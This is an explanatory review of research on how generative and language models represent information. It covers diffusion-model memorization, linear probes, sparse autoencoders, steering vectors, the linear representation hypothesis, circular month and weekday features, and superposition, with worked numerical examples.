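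The results on scrambled faces support the same conclusion. A Wiener filter would do equally well on faces and scrambled faces, since scrambling only changes the order of the pixels, but Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network did not. In their revised summary, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that a network's design affects picture quality, but say its main role is to capture the patterns of locality in the data. Together, the experiments suggest that the data determine which pixels are worth combining and the design determines how easily a network can learn to combine them.

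### Good pictures come before copies

The length of training also affects whether a model copies its training pictures. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 small grayscale pictures of faces and checked the generated pictures for copies throughout training. They counted a picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

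The pictures made by a network with 4 million weights stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, however many training pictures there were. Copies of training pictures began to appear after roughly 300 steps for every picture in the training set. By this rule, a model trained on 1,000 faces makes good new pictures from step 100,000 to about step 300,000, and a model trained on 32,768 faces does so until almost step 10 million. With only 128 faces, copying begins before the pictures are good.

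Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that all models had seen each picture equally often. Copying still began later in proportion to the size of the set, so the delay can't be explained by a model seeing each picture less often when there are more of them.

Their explanation is that networks learn smooth functions before abrupt ones. At low noise, the perfect denoiser's estimate jumps from one training picture to another. In the one-pixel example with a noise strength of 0.3, the estimate goes from −0.98 to 0.98 as the noisy value goes from −0.2 to 0.2. A smoother function is easier to learn and is nearly the same for any large sample of faces. The jumps depend on the particular training pictures and take longer to learn when there are more pictures. Above a certain number of pictures, the network has too few weights to learn the jumps at all.

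This explanation is compatible with both sides of the dispute over locality because it concerns when a model approaches the perfect denoiser, not which smooth function it learns first. The figure of 300 steps is not a reliable estimate for commercial generators, because the largest network in the study had 16 million weights and the experiments on faces used a simpler training method than most developers use. With the more common method, tests on artificial data showed the same two stages after far fewer steps.

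The thesis *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (Pham, 2026) found that models near the transition from copying to generating new pictures also produce pictures that are far from every training picture but very close to one another. Pham calls these "spurious", after the false memories that form in overloaded memory networks. They were most common at about 4,900 training pictures in models trained on photos of churches. Pham also found possible examples in Stable Diffusion, where a prompt led to the same picture from four different noise patterns. So even if a picture matches nothing in the training set, the model may generate it repeatedly.

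### Depth and objects in the activations

The theories above treat the denoiser as a function from noisy pictures to clean ones. Other researchers have looked at its activations, mostly in larger models that draw from prompts. In an early study, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2023), Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg trained linear probes on an early version of Stable Diffusion. These probes are simple formulas that read a property off an activation. Even early in denoising, when a person would see little but noise in the picture, the probes could tell the foreground from the background and estimate how far away each part of the scene was. Using the probes to change the activations changed the layout of the finished picture, so the model used this information.

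The model had trained only on flat pictures and captions, and no pixel records distance. This is harder to reconcile with the claim about surface associations than the patch mosaics are, though a photo contains many cues to distance, such as blur and relative size.

A probe finds only the property researchers train it to find, while a sparse autoencoder produces its own list of features. The autoencoder is a second network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each direction represents.

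Image models pose a problem for sparse autoencoders that language models do not, because the denoiser runs many times for each picture and its activations change gradually. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, recorded one layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points during denoising. A linear formula predicted about two thirds of the variation in later activations from the activation at the previous point. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the whole sequence uses much of its dictionary to represent this carried-over content. Yeung and colleagues therefore trained theirs on the first activation and, for each later point, only the part that the formula did not predict.

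The new dictionary accounted for 31% of the variation in these unpredicted changes, compared with 18% for an ordinary one. It was worse at reproducing the activations themselves (47% compared with 58%), but its features were easier to place in time. By one measure, 59% of them made most of their change between two neighboring points, compared with 37% in the ordinary dictionary. When the researchers switched the prompt partway through generation, they could identify the time of the switch from the few features that had changed most.

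Even the better of these dictionaries leaves more than two thirds of the new content at each stage unexplained, so the features are only a partial list of what the layer encodes.

### Changing a picture through its features

To show that a feature affects the picture, researchers have to change the feature and look at the result. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 sparse autoencoders on two image transformers that generate a picture in a single step. For each feature, they collected the image patches that activated it most strongly and used SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, to match those patches with text. To turn a dress red, their program looks for the feature that best fits the difference between "red dress" and "dress". It then adds that feature's direction to the activations at the dress's location, leaving the prompt and the starting noise unchanged.

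They tried this on 1,000 cases covering colors, materials, textures and other details, and compared it with a method that had access to activations from a picture that already had the desired property. A single feature achieved up to 86% of that method's improvement in how well the changed region matched the description.

The figure is probably too high, because it comes from the best of the tested setups, with the best strength chosen separately for each case. SigLIP 2 both selected the features and scored the results, which gave an advantage to features that SigLIP 2 scores highly. Stronger changes were not always better. In one example, doubling the strength nearly doubled the change to the rest of the picture without improving the match. Some dictionaries reproduced the activations accurately even though many of their features were rarely active, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to how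 many usable features a dictionary has.

How much else changes is the main question in *CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). Its method learns which entries in a dictionary go with a named concept, such as smiling, and strengthens those. The score is the change in the intended attribute divided by the average change in all the others:

| Attribute | Score with *CASL* | Best score among five editing methods |
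|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Beard | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Young | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Big nose | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Only the lead for smiling is large, and even those scores varied widely between pictures. A score near 1 means that enlarging the nose changed other attributes about as much, on average, as it changed the nose. The model may not represent nose size separately from the rest of the face, or the dictionary may have failed to separate them, and the scores don't show which.

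He et al. measured only how well their features add a property. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, tests whether the same features can both add and remove an object, since a feature that stands for horses should do both. For each of 20 kinds of object, his program finds a set of at most 64 features that distinguish the object's part of the picture from the background. It weakens these features to remove the object, or adds their directions to put the object in place of something else. Both worked reasonably well in SDXL-Turbo, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion. Removal is the harder test of whether the set is complete, because later layers can restore the object from the prompt or from features that the program missed.

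## Concepts as directions, circles and curves

Xu and colleagues added a vector to an image model's activations to turn a dress red, which works only if "red" corresponds to a direction in those activations. Researchers call the general version of this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form holds that a network represents every feature it uses as a direction, while its weak form holds only that some features have directions. A single feature without a direction would refute the strong form. Lee and colleagues point out that the weak form is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". They counted 447 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2025, up from two in 2022, and many of these assumed the hypothesis was true to justify a method.

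### From two averages to a direction

The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this for traits such as a preference for immediate rewards. One question offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. The program runs each question twice, once followed by the impatient answer and once by the patient one, and records the activation at the answer in one layer. The direction is

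s = average activation for impatient answers − average activation for patient answers

Both averages cover the same questions, so subtracting one from the other cancels what the two sets have in common. Activations in the model Braun tested have 4,096 entries, but two are enough for an example. If the averages are (3, 1) for impatient answers and (1, 0) for patient ones, then *s* = (3, 1) − (1, 0) = (2, 1).

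To read the trait off a new activation *h*, the program measures how far *h* lies along the line through the two averages. If *m* is the point halfway between them, here (2, 0.5), then

position = 2(h − m) · s / (s · s)

This gives −1 at the patient average and 1 at the impatient one. For an activation of (2.5, 1.5), it gives 2 × 2 / 5 = 0.8, which is close to the impatient average. A linear probe also computes a dot product and adds a constant, w · h + b, but training chooses *w* and *b* to separate the two groups as well as possible. The direction of *w* can differ from that of *s* when the activations in each group are spread out unevenly.

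Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model is running:

new h = h + λs

With λ = 1, an activation at the patient average, (1, 0), moves to the impatient average, (3, 1). If the model then chooses the 10 dollars more often, the direction affects its behavior, which a successful reading alone cannot show.

### Where researchers have found directions

The theoretical case for directions is strongest at the last layer. There, the softmax makes the logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' probabilities a dot product:

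log (P(queen) / P(king)) = h · (u_queen − u_king)

where *u* is a token's vector in the unembedding. Adding a vector *v* to *h* therefore changes this logarithm by v · (u_queen − u_king), whatever text came before. If woman − man and actress − actor point roughly the same way as queen − king, then one vector shifts all three pairs toward the female word.

Park and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee and colleagues summarize, formalized this. Using pairs of words that differ in one respect, they distinguished three meanings of "linear": the differences between the paired words lie in a shared subspace, a probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. They showed that a suitable way of measuring angles unifies the three. In Meta's Llama 2 7B, they found directions for gender, plurals, translation into French, and countries and their capitals, but not for the relation of parts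 to wholes. The directions of unrelated concepts were perpendicular, but this is weak evidence because random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular too.

The account covers only the last layer, but most experiments find the clearest directions in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering for traits such as sycophancy and truthfulness worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

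Probes can also estimate quantities. Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes on Llama 2 and Pythia models to estimate the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books. Each estimate is a weighted sum of the activation's entries. The estimates improved over roughly the first half of the layers and then leveled off.

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested both reading and steering in four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They looked for directions that represent membership in a group, such as "part of Japan" or "is a mammal", across places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. For a prompt like "Tokyo is part of", they approximated the model's computation from the activation at "Tokyo" to a later activation at "Japan" with one matrix and a constant vector. They ran this approximation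 backwards to turn "Japan" into a direction among the activations for cities. To check that the method generalized, they fitted it on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on places in Asia and Africa. They kept only the items the model could classify correctly in a multiple-choice test.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction with the largest dot product matched the correct group for 75% of test items, averaged over the five subjects. A standard linear classifier scored 55%, even though its training included some of the test data. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the correct answers among items at the same level, accuracy fell below 2% in all four models, so the directions encoded more than the difference between cities and countries.

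To steer the model, they subtracted the direction for an item's own group and added the direction for another group. The model should then complete "Paris is part of" with "Germany" instead of "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, the new group became more probable than the old one in 56% of cases, compared with 0.14% for random vectors of the same length. The new group became the most probable of all the answer choices in only 31% of cases, up from 1% without steering.

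### A readable property may go unused

Accuracy in reading did not predict how well steering worked. The table gives the share of correct readings and of successful steering attempts for two of the five subjects:

| Model | Places, reading | Places, steering | Organisms, reading | Organisms, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
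| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

In Qwen3 14B, a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's activations, correctly identified an organism's group in 80% of cases, but changing the activations along the same directions had the intended effect in only 12%. The model may answer from other information in its activations. Or it may use these directions in combination with others, so that changing the activations along them alone has little effect. A probe cannot distinguish these cases from one where the model relies on these directions alone, because researchers train the probe separately and the model never uses its formula.

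Lee and colleagues therefore separate two claims that much of the literature runs together. The first is that a feature is linearly represented, which they define for one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. It holds if some matrix *W* and vector *b* satisfy

average of loss(Wh + b, true value of the feature) ≤ ε

where *h* is the activation at that layer, the average runs over the dataset, and ε is an error limit chosen in advance. The second claim is that the model uses this representation. It holds if a specified change to the activation produces the corresponding change in the model's output on the same dataset.

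Researchers use "gender" for both the feature that turns "king" into "queen" and the one behind a stereotyped continuation of "I asked the nurse a question", but the two need not share a direction. A poor choice of feature can also hide a direction that exists. In a small model of the board game Othello, probes were bad at telling black pieces from white but almost perfect at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Each new model needs new tests, so no finite list of successes can establish the hypothesis in general.

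### Frequent pairs have directions more often

Directions appear more often for some kinds of knowledge than for others. According to Lee and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital in the models GPT-J and OLMo 7B. They tested whether a single formula, Wh + b, could turn the first item's activation, h, into the second item's activation for every pair in a relation. This tended to work when the two items often occurred together in the training data, as countries and capitals do, and to fail for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

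Earlier work had found the same contrast between capitals and chief executives, even though the models had learned both relations well. A model can therefore learn a relation without representing it linearly. The link to frequency is plausible, since the directions in word vectors also come from co-occurrence, but it is only a correlation. Relations whose items often occur together may also differ from others in other ways, such as regularity.

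### When steering backfires

Steering vectors often work on average but fail on individual prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that for many prompts the vector moved the answer in the wrong direction, partly because of a bias toward particular answers, such as "A" over "B". Traits that were hard to steer in one model were mostly hard to steer in another, so much of the problem seems to depend on the trait and the questions, not the model.

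Braun looked for an explanation in the activations of Llama 2-7B-Chat, now an old model. The study covered 36 traits, using 250 questions to compute each vector and 500 others to test it. It measured success by the change in the gap between the scores of the two possible answers.

Steering was more reliable when the differences between the two answers' activations pointed in similar directions for all the questions. For the traits that were hardest to steer, these differences were widely scattered, and some were perpendicular to their average. If the differences for two questions are equally long and at right angles, adding their average to an activation moves it only half as far as it should go in the right direction, and equally far in an irrelevant one. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two answers formed clearly separate groups along the line between their averages.

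Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple for traits that the model represents nonlinearly. The correlations support this, but the questions themselves could also cause the scattered differences. If a set of questions about one trait actually tests several, the average difference will be a poor direction even if each trait has a good one. It is also harder to speak of a single direction for a trait because seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in clearly different directions yet worked about equally well.

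Scaling up a steering vector does not solve the problem, because large multiples make the text worse. They can push activations into regions that the later layers were not trained on.

### Which vectors count as the same

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is incomplete until it specifies which changes leave a representation essentially the same. Suppose that a steering vector and a probe are both (1, 1), and that the first entry of every activation is then multiplied by ten, as if converting centimeters to millimeters. The steering vector becomes (10, 1) because it describes a movement between activations. The probe becomes (0.1, 1) because it has to give the same readings as before. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine similarity drops from 1 to 0.20.

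A probe and a steering vector are therefore different kinds of object, though programs store both as lists of numbers. Comparing their directions requires choosing how to measure angles, which is also why Park and colleagues needed a special measure for their account.

A cosine similarity between two queries can reflect how the model's weights happen to be written, which limits what researchers can claim from it. Attention uses only the dot products of queries with keys. If the weights made the first entry of every query ten times as large and the first entry of every key ten times as small, the attention scores and the model's output would stay the same, but the angles between queries would change. Two models that behave identically can therefore have different cosine similarities. Fewer such changes are possible in models that rotate queries and keys to encode position. Rescaling queries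 and keys in this way does not affect the residual stream, where researchers do most of their probing and steering.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims, and that evidence for one does not automatically support another. They also note that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. It can occupy a plane, where its values can form a circle.

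### November plus five months

Co-occurrence arranges months in a circle. A single direction would represent them poorly because it would put December and January, which are consecutive, at opposite ends. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports circles for months and weekdays inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B.

The two coordinates of a point on a unit circle constrain each other, so if the first is 1, the second must be 0. Latitude and longitude also take up two dimensions, but they are separate quantities, and you can't infer much about a place's longitude from its latitude. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation of the axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Real activations meet this definition only approximately, so the researchers measured how far each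 candidate feature was from splitting.

To find the circle, they trained a probe with two outputs. For month number *n*, the target is

(cos(30° × n), sin(30° × n))

January is then at 30 degrees, April at 120 and November at 330. Adding months is a rotation. Five months correspond to 150 degrees, so five months after November is at 330 + 150 = 480 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 120 degrees, which is April. In coordinates, the rotation takes November at (0.87, −0.5) to April at (−0.5, 0.87).

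Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 143 of 144 questions about months correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125. On questions about weekdays, Llama got only 29 of 49 right and Mistral 31. GPT-2 got only 10 of the month questions right even though it also represents the months in a circle, so the circle alone is not enough for a model to calculate the answers.

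The researchers then changed the activation at the name of the month or day. They moved its point on the circle to the position of a different month or day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt with the other name. When they moved the point elsewhere inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. The two-dimensional circle was therefore enough to specify the starting month or day.

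This is strong evidence against the original, one-dimensional form of the strong hypothesis. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are "linear" in a broader sense, since each lies in a plane that simple probes can find.

### Llama adds instead of rotating

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B adds ordinary numbers and then converts the sum into a month. It does not rotate the circle, even though the geometry would make that convenient. To find the month five months after November, it adds 5 and 11 to get 16, then converts 16 to April.

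The researchers detected the sum by transferring parts of activations between prompts. When they took the relevant part from a question asking which month is six months after August, at layer 18 and the last position, and put it into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. (Sometimes it answered 114, probably because months never require it to represent hundreds.) Across such transfers, the model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, including answers with an extra hundred, and never named a month. Sums of 9 and 21 led to different numbers although both correspond to September, which a point on the circle of months could not distinguish. In the opposite direction, transferring the activation for 6 + 8 made the model answer "February" to a question about months.

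Consistent with this account, the result starts to appear at layer 18, but a probe can't reliably find a circle at the last position until layers 22 to 25. The model's mistakes also fit. Most occur when the answer passes the end of the year, which would be no harder for a rotation than any other case. When the offset was more than a year, such as twenty months after October, the model often gave the wrong month, but the transfers showed that it had computed the right sum in 63% of cases.

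Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of this addition, and the same neurons are used for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They represent a number by its position in cycles of 2, 5 and 10. The calculation therefore does involve circles, but the cycle lengths suit decimal arithmetic rather than the calendar.

The two studies are compatible because they cover different steps. The circle at the word "August" specifies which month the question is about, and a later layer does the arithmetic in another form. But Engels and colleagues described the circles as the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks, and that claim is too strong for Llama.

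### What lies between Monday and Tuesday

If the circle of weekdays is continuous, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also mean something. Engels and colleagues saw hints of this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation slightly toward Sunday and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) proposes steering along such curves instead of in a straight line. A straight path between two distant days crosses the middle of the circle, where the model's activations do not normally lie, while the curve passes through the days between. In the paper's experiments, moving along the curve changed the model's output smoothly.

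Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the continuous interpretation, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found little support for it. When they moved an activation around the ring at layer 2, the output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as though the model were switching between seven states. When they moved it at layer 28 instead, the output changed smoothly, which explains the earlier result. Few layers remain after that point, so a gradual change in the activation produces a gradual change in the word scores.

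They then tested whether the points between the days represent time of day. Clock times moved the activation around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as unrelated phrases such as "notably dusty" did. Neighboring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. In sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", steering halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by about a minute. A change of the same size off the ring, along the difference between "late" and "early", moved the prediction by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has its own direction, almost perpendicular to the plane of the weekdays.

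When a sentence was uncertain about the day, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation moved toward the center but stayed at the angle of one day rather than falling between the two. For an even split, its distance from the center was 21% to 27% smaller than for a sentence that gave only one day.

Ordinary text also left gaps between the days. Gupta and colleagues collected nearly 50,000 web passages, each ending in a weekday. The activations for each day were widely scattered, but when the researchers replaced the weekday in each passage with each of the other six, they found that the preceding text mostly shifted all seven points together. Removing this shift left seven clusters and reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius.

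Separate states are easier to find with weekdays, because there are only seven and each has its own token. Part of the stepwise pattern came from the scores of the weekday words, although a weaker version remained without those scores. Still, the results show that a smooth curve drawn through a few averages is not evidence that the model uses the space between them.

### Counting the characters in a line

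The length of a line of text takes many more values. In texts with a fixed line width, such as old emails, a model that predicts the next token also has to predict where each line ends. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one example, lines are up to 50 characters long, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", but adding it and the space before it would make the line 51 characters long, so the model has to break the line first. In a version about element 50, "tin" brings the line to 46 characters, so it fits.

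The model receives tokens as ID numbers, without their lengths or any picture of the page. It has to learn how many characters each token has and keep a running total. This is hard to describe as a surface association between words, because the same word needs a line break before it in one place and not in another.

After the first layer, a linear probe accounts for 98.5% of the variation in the number of characters, even though the model does not represent the count along just one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions were needed to capture 95% of its variation. Both findings can be true, just as height alone identifies every step of a spiral staircase even though the steps also go around in a circle.

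The curve is a compromise between two simpler designs. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use 150 dimensions. Putting them all on one line would use one dimension but leave neighboring counts hard to tell apart. A curve that bends through a few dimensions separates neighboring counts better than a line does. In a large learned dictionary of features, ten features cover the curve in overlapping sections, such as one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65.

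Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the curve's six dimensions from an early layer made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminum example, they replaced the part of the activation in these dimensions with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a line break.

The model represents the line width on a second curve and compares it with the current position by rotating the position vector. In a simplified version with circles, each character corresponds to 5 degrees, so a position of 42 is at 210 degrees and a width of 50 is at 250. An attention head whose matrices rotate positions by 40 degrees moves 42 exactly onto 50. The two vectors then have the largest possible dot product, so the head responds most strongly when eight characters are left. At position 24, the rotated vector is at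 160 degrees, perpendicular to the width vector, and the dot product is zero. Claude has several such heads with different rotations, which together give a precise estimate of the space left.

The last step is linear. The model places the number of characters left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. With one on the horizontal axis of a graph and the other on the vertical, a straight diagonal line separates the words that fit from those that do not.

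A model can also use a curved representation in a mostly linear way. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picks the largest of several numbers. The model represents the numbers on a curve but mostly uses a linear component of it. The task requires only the order of the numbers, which position along one direction provides.

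### Separating straight parts from curved ones

These findings suggest that an activation can contain both kinds of representation at once. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, write it as

h = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … + p₁ + p₂ + …

where each *c* is the direction of a feature, each *a* is its strength, and each *p* is a point on a circle or other curve. They propose a way to separate the two kinds of term without knowing the features in advance.

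The method uses the tangent space, the set of directions in which an activation can move and still be one the model could produce. When a feature with a single direction becomes stronger or weaker, the activation moves along that direction, so the feature's contribution lies entirely within the tangent space. For a feature whose values lie on a circle around the origin, the contribution is the arrow from the origin to a point on the circle. The point can move only along the circle, at right angles to that arrow, so the contribution lies entirely outside the tangent space.

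In the example activation (2, 1, 0), the first entry is the strength of an ordinary feature and the other two give a point on a circle. The strength can change along (1, 0, 0), and the point can move along (0, 0, 1). The part of the activation that lies in these two directions is (2, 0, 0), which is the ordinary feature. The remainder, (0, 1, 0), is the point on the circle.

Mackey and colleagues tested this on a small network trained both to add numbers on a cycle of 53 and to reproduce a list of eight numbers. Such networks use circles for this kind of addition, while reproducing the list needs only directions. When the researchers kept only the tangent part of the activations, the network could still reproduce the list, but its addition was no better than guessing. With only the remainder, it still added perfectly but made large errors in the lists. The separation is less clean for other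 shapes, because a curve that does not circle the origin can contribute to both parts.

Researchers tested how well each part of an activation revealed information such as intermediate answers in three language models with 3 to 7 billion weights. They used the J-lens, a tool that turns an activation into scores for words. In Qwen2.5 7B, the tangent part alone gave better readings than the whole activation on five of six sets of tests and equally good ones on the sixth. The pattern was different for arithmetic in the other two models. In OLMo 2 7B, the curved remainder gave better readings than the whole activation. In Llama 3.2 3B, either part alone gave worse readings, so the model seems to need both.

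Mackey and colleagues conclude that linear features carry most of the information that people can interpret. The test is biased toward that conclusion, because the J-lens applies a single matrix to every activation and may miss what a model encodes in the shape of a curve.

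## How a vector holds more concepts than it has dimensions

An activation in Meta's Llama 2 7B has 4,096 entries, so at most 4,096 directions can all be perpendicular. A model that can write about chess openings, tax law and small towns in Wales probably needs many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the extra features by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others, which causes little error if only a few features are active at a time.

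### Room for nearly perpendicular directions

In a plane, no third arrow can be nearly perpendicular to both of two arrows that are already at right angles. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two arrows are nearly perpendicular. To see why, take two random arrows of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions and rotate the axes so that one of them points along the first axis. Their cosine similarity is then the first entry of the other arrow. The squares of that arrow's 4,096 entries add up to 1, and because its direction is random, each square is 1/4,096 on average. The cosine similarity therefore typically differs from 0 by about 1/64, or 0.016, so the angle is about 1 degree away from a right angle.

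Much larger overlaps are extremely rare. A set of 100,000 random directions contains about 5 billion pairs, and on average fewer than one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.1 or below −0.1.

Small overlaps can still add up. Suppose an activation is the sum of several feature directions of length 1. Its dot product with one active feature's direction is 1, plus a small positive or negative overlap for every other active feature. If each overlap is about 1/64 in size, 100 of them typically add up to about √100 / 64, or 0.16, so the feature is still easy to detect. With 4,096 other active features, the overlaps typically add up to about 1, which is as large as the feature's own contribution. The number of features that are active at once therefore matters more than the number that exist. Researchers call features sparse if each is active only rarely.

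### Sharing dimensions in a toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values and then restore it. The network multiplies the list, *f*, by a matrix *W* to get a shorter vector, *h*, and estimates the original values from it:

h = Wf

estimate = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of *W* is the direction of one feature, *b* is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training lowers the squared error of the estimate.

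In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, and *h* is the first minus the second. The network reads the first feature from positive values of *h* and the second from negative ones:

| Active features | *h* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | (0, 0) |
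| Only the first | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Only the second | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Both | 0 | (0, 0), which is wrong |

Errors occur only when both features are active, which has probability *p*² if they are independent. Both estimates are then wrong, so the expected squared error is 2*p*². Storing the first feature perfectly and always guessing 0 for the second would instead give an error of *p*. If each feature is active 5% of the time, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.05 without. If each is active more than half the time, sharing is worse. The advantage of sharing also depends on the ReLU, because the best linear formula leaves half the variation in each feature unexplained, however rare the features are.

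Three features fit in a plane if their arrows are 120 degrees apart. Each pair has a cosine similarity of −0.5, so when one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. But if all three are equally active, the arrows cancel out and *h* is the same as when none is active. Five arrows can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, in which neighbors have a cosine similarity of 0.31. Setting *b* to −0.31 removes that overlap but lowers the reading of an active feature from 1 to 0.69.

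Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons in their trained networks when features were sparse. When features were active most of the time, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. Some features may also go unrepresented because *h* is too short. According to *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), a network of this type represents more features as *h* gets longer, until it represents them all.

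These experiments show that training can produce superposition, but the researchers supplied the features and made them sparse. In a language model, nobody knows in advance what the features are.

### How many features fit

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, estimated that Llama 2 7B has room for about 40 million nearly perpendicular directions. Guha allowed unrelated directions to overlap by up to 0.0645, which is the average cosine similarity between tokens in the model's embedding table plus two standard deviations. Guha then used a program to arrange up to 32,000 vectors so that their largest overlap was as small as possible, and fitted a formula to the results.

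The figure of 40 million is very uncertain. A simpler formula from the same paper fits the results almost as well:

number of directions ≤ d × e^(d × ε² / 1.293)

Here *d* is the number of dimensions and ε the overlap limit. For Llama 2 7B, this formula gives about 2 billion. Both formulas extrapolate far beyond 32,000 vectors and are very sensitive to ε. In a model with 8,192 dimensions, raising ε from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by more than 800,000. Guha therefore considers the numbers useful mainly for comparing models, and notes that a model does not necessarily use every direction it has room for.

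The model must also be able to read features back when several are active. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many dimensions this takes if each feature has one fixed linear formula that must work for every combination of up to *k* active features. For *m* features in total, a number of dimensions proportional to

k² log m

is enough, and the minimum is only slightly lower. Because *m* is inside the logarithm, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling the number of features active at once requires about four times as many dimensions. More complex methods of reading need a number roughly proportional to *k*, but they involve more than the single dot product with which a neuron starts.

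Garg and colleagues also point out that the directions of different features don't have to be nearly perpendicular to one another. For example, if "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.6, but the probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Each feature's probe does have to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features.

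### Taking an activation apart

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large unknown set, a sparse autoencoder might be able to recover the set from many examples. In its basic form, this second network calculates

f = ReLU(Ah + a)

ĥ = Df + c

where the columns of *D* are the dictionary's directions, *f* lists how strongly each one is active, and ĥ is the reconstructed activation. Training adjusts *A*, *D*, *a* and *c* to lower

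loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active entries, and λ sets its weight. The columns of *D* have a fixed length, since otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the columns longer and the strengths smaller. Many newer versions drop the penalty and keep only a set number of the strongest entries.

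Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). The first two entries reproduce it exactly with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third entry alone also reproduces it exactly, with a strength of 2, so it has the lower penalty.

Anthropic (2023) concluded that neurons were not natural units for people to interpret, so it used such dictionaries to study a small language model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's mid-sized model at the time. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million entries. They found features for particular people and places, types of computer code and abstract concepts.

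The best-known feature was active when the input was about the Golden Gate Bridge. It responded to mentions in several languages and to photos, although the dictionary was trained only on text. Its closest neighbors included features for other places in San Francisco and California, according to a summary in *i am the golden gate bridge*. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal strength, Claude started claiming to be the bridge.

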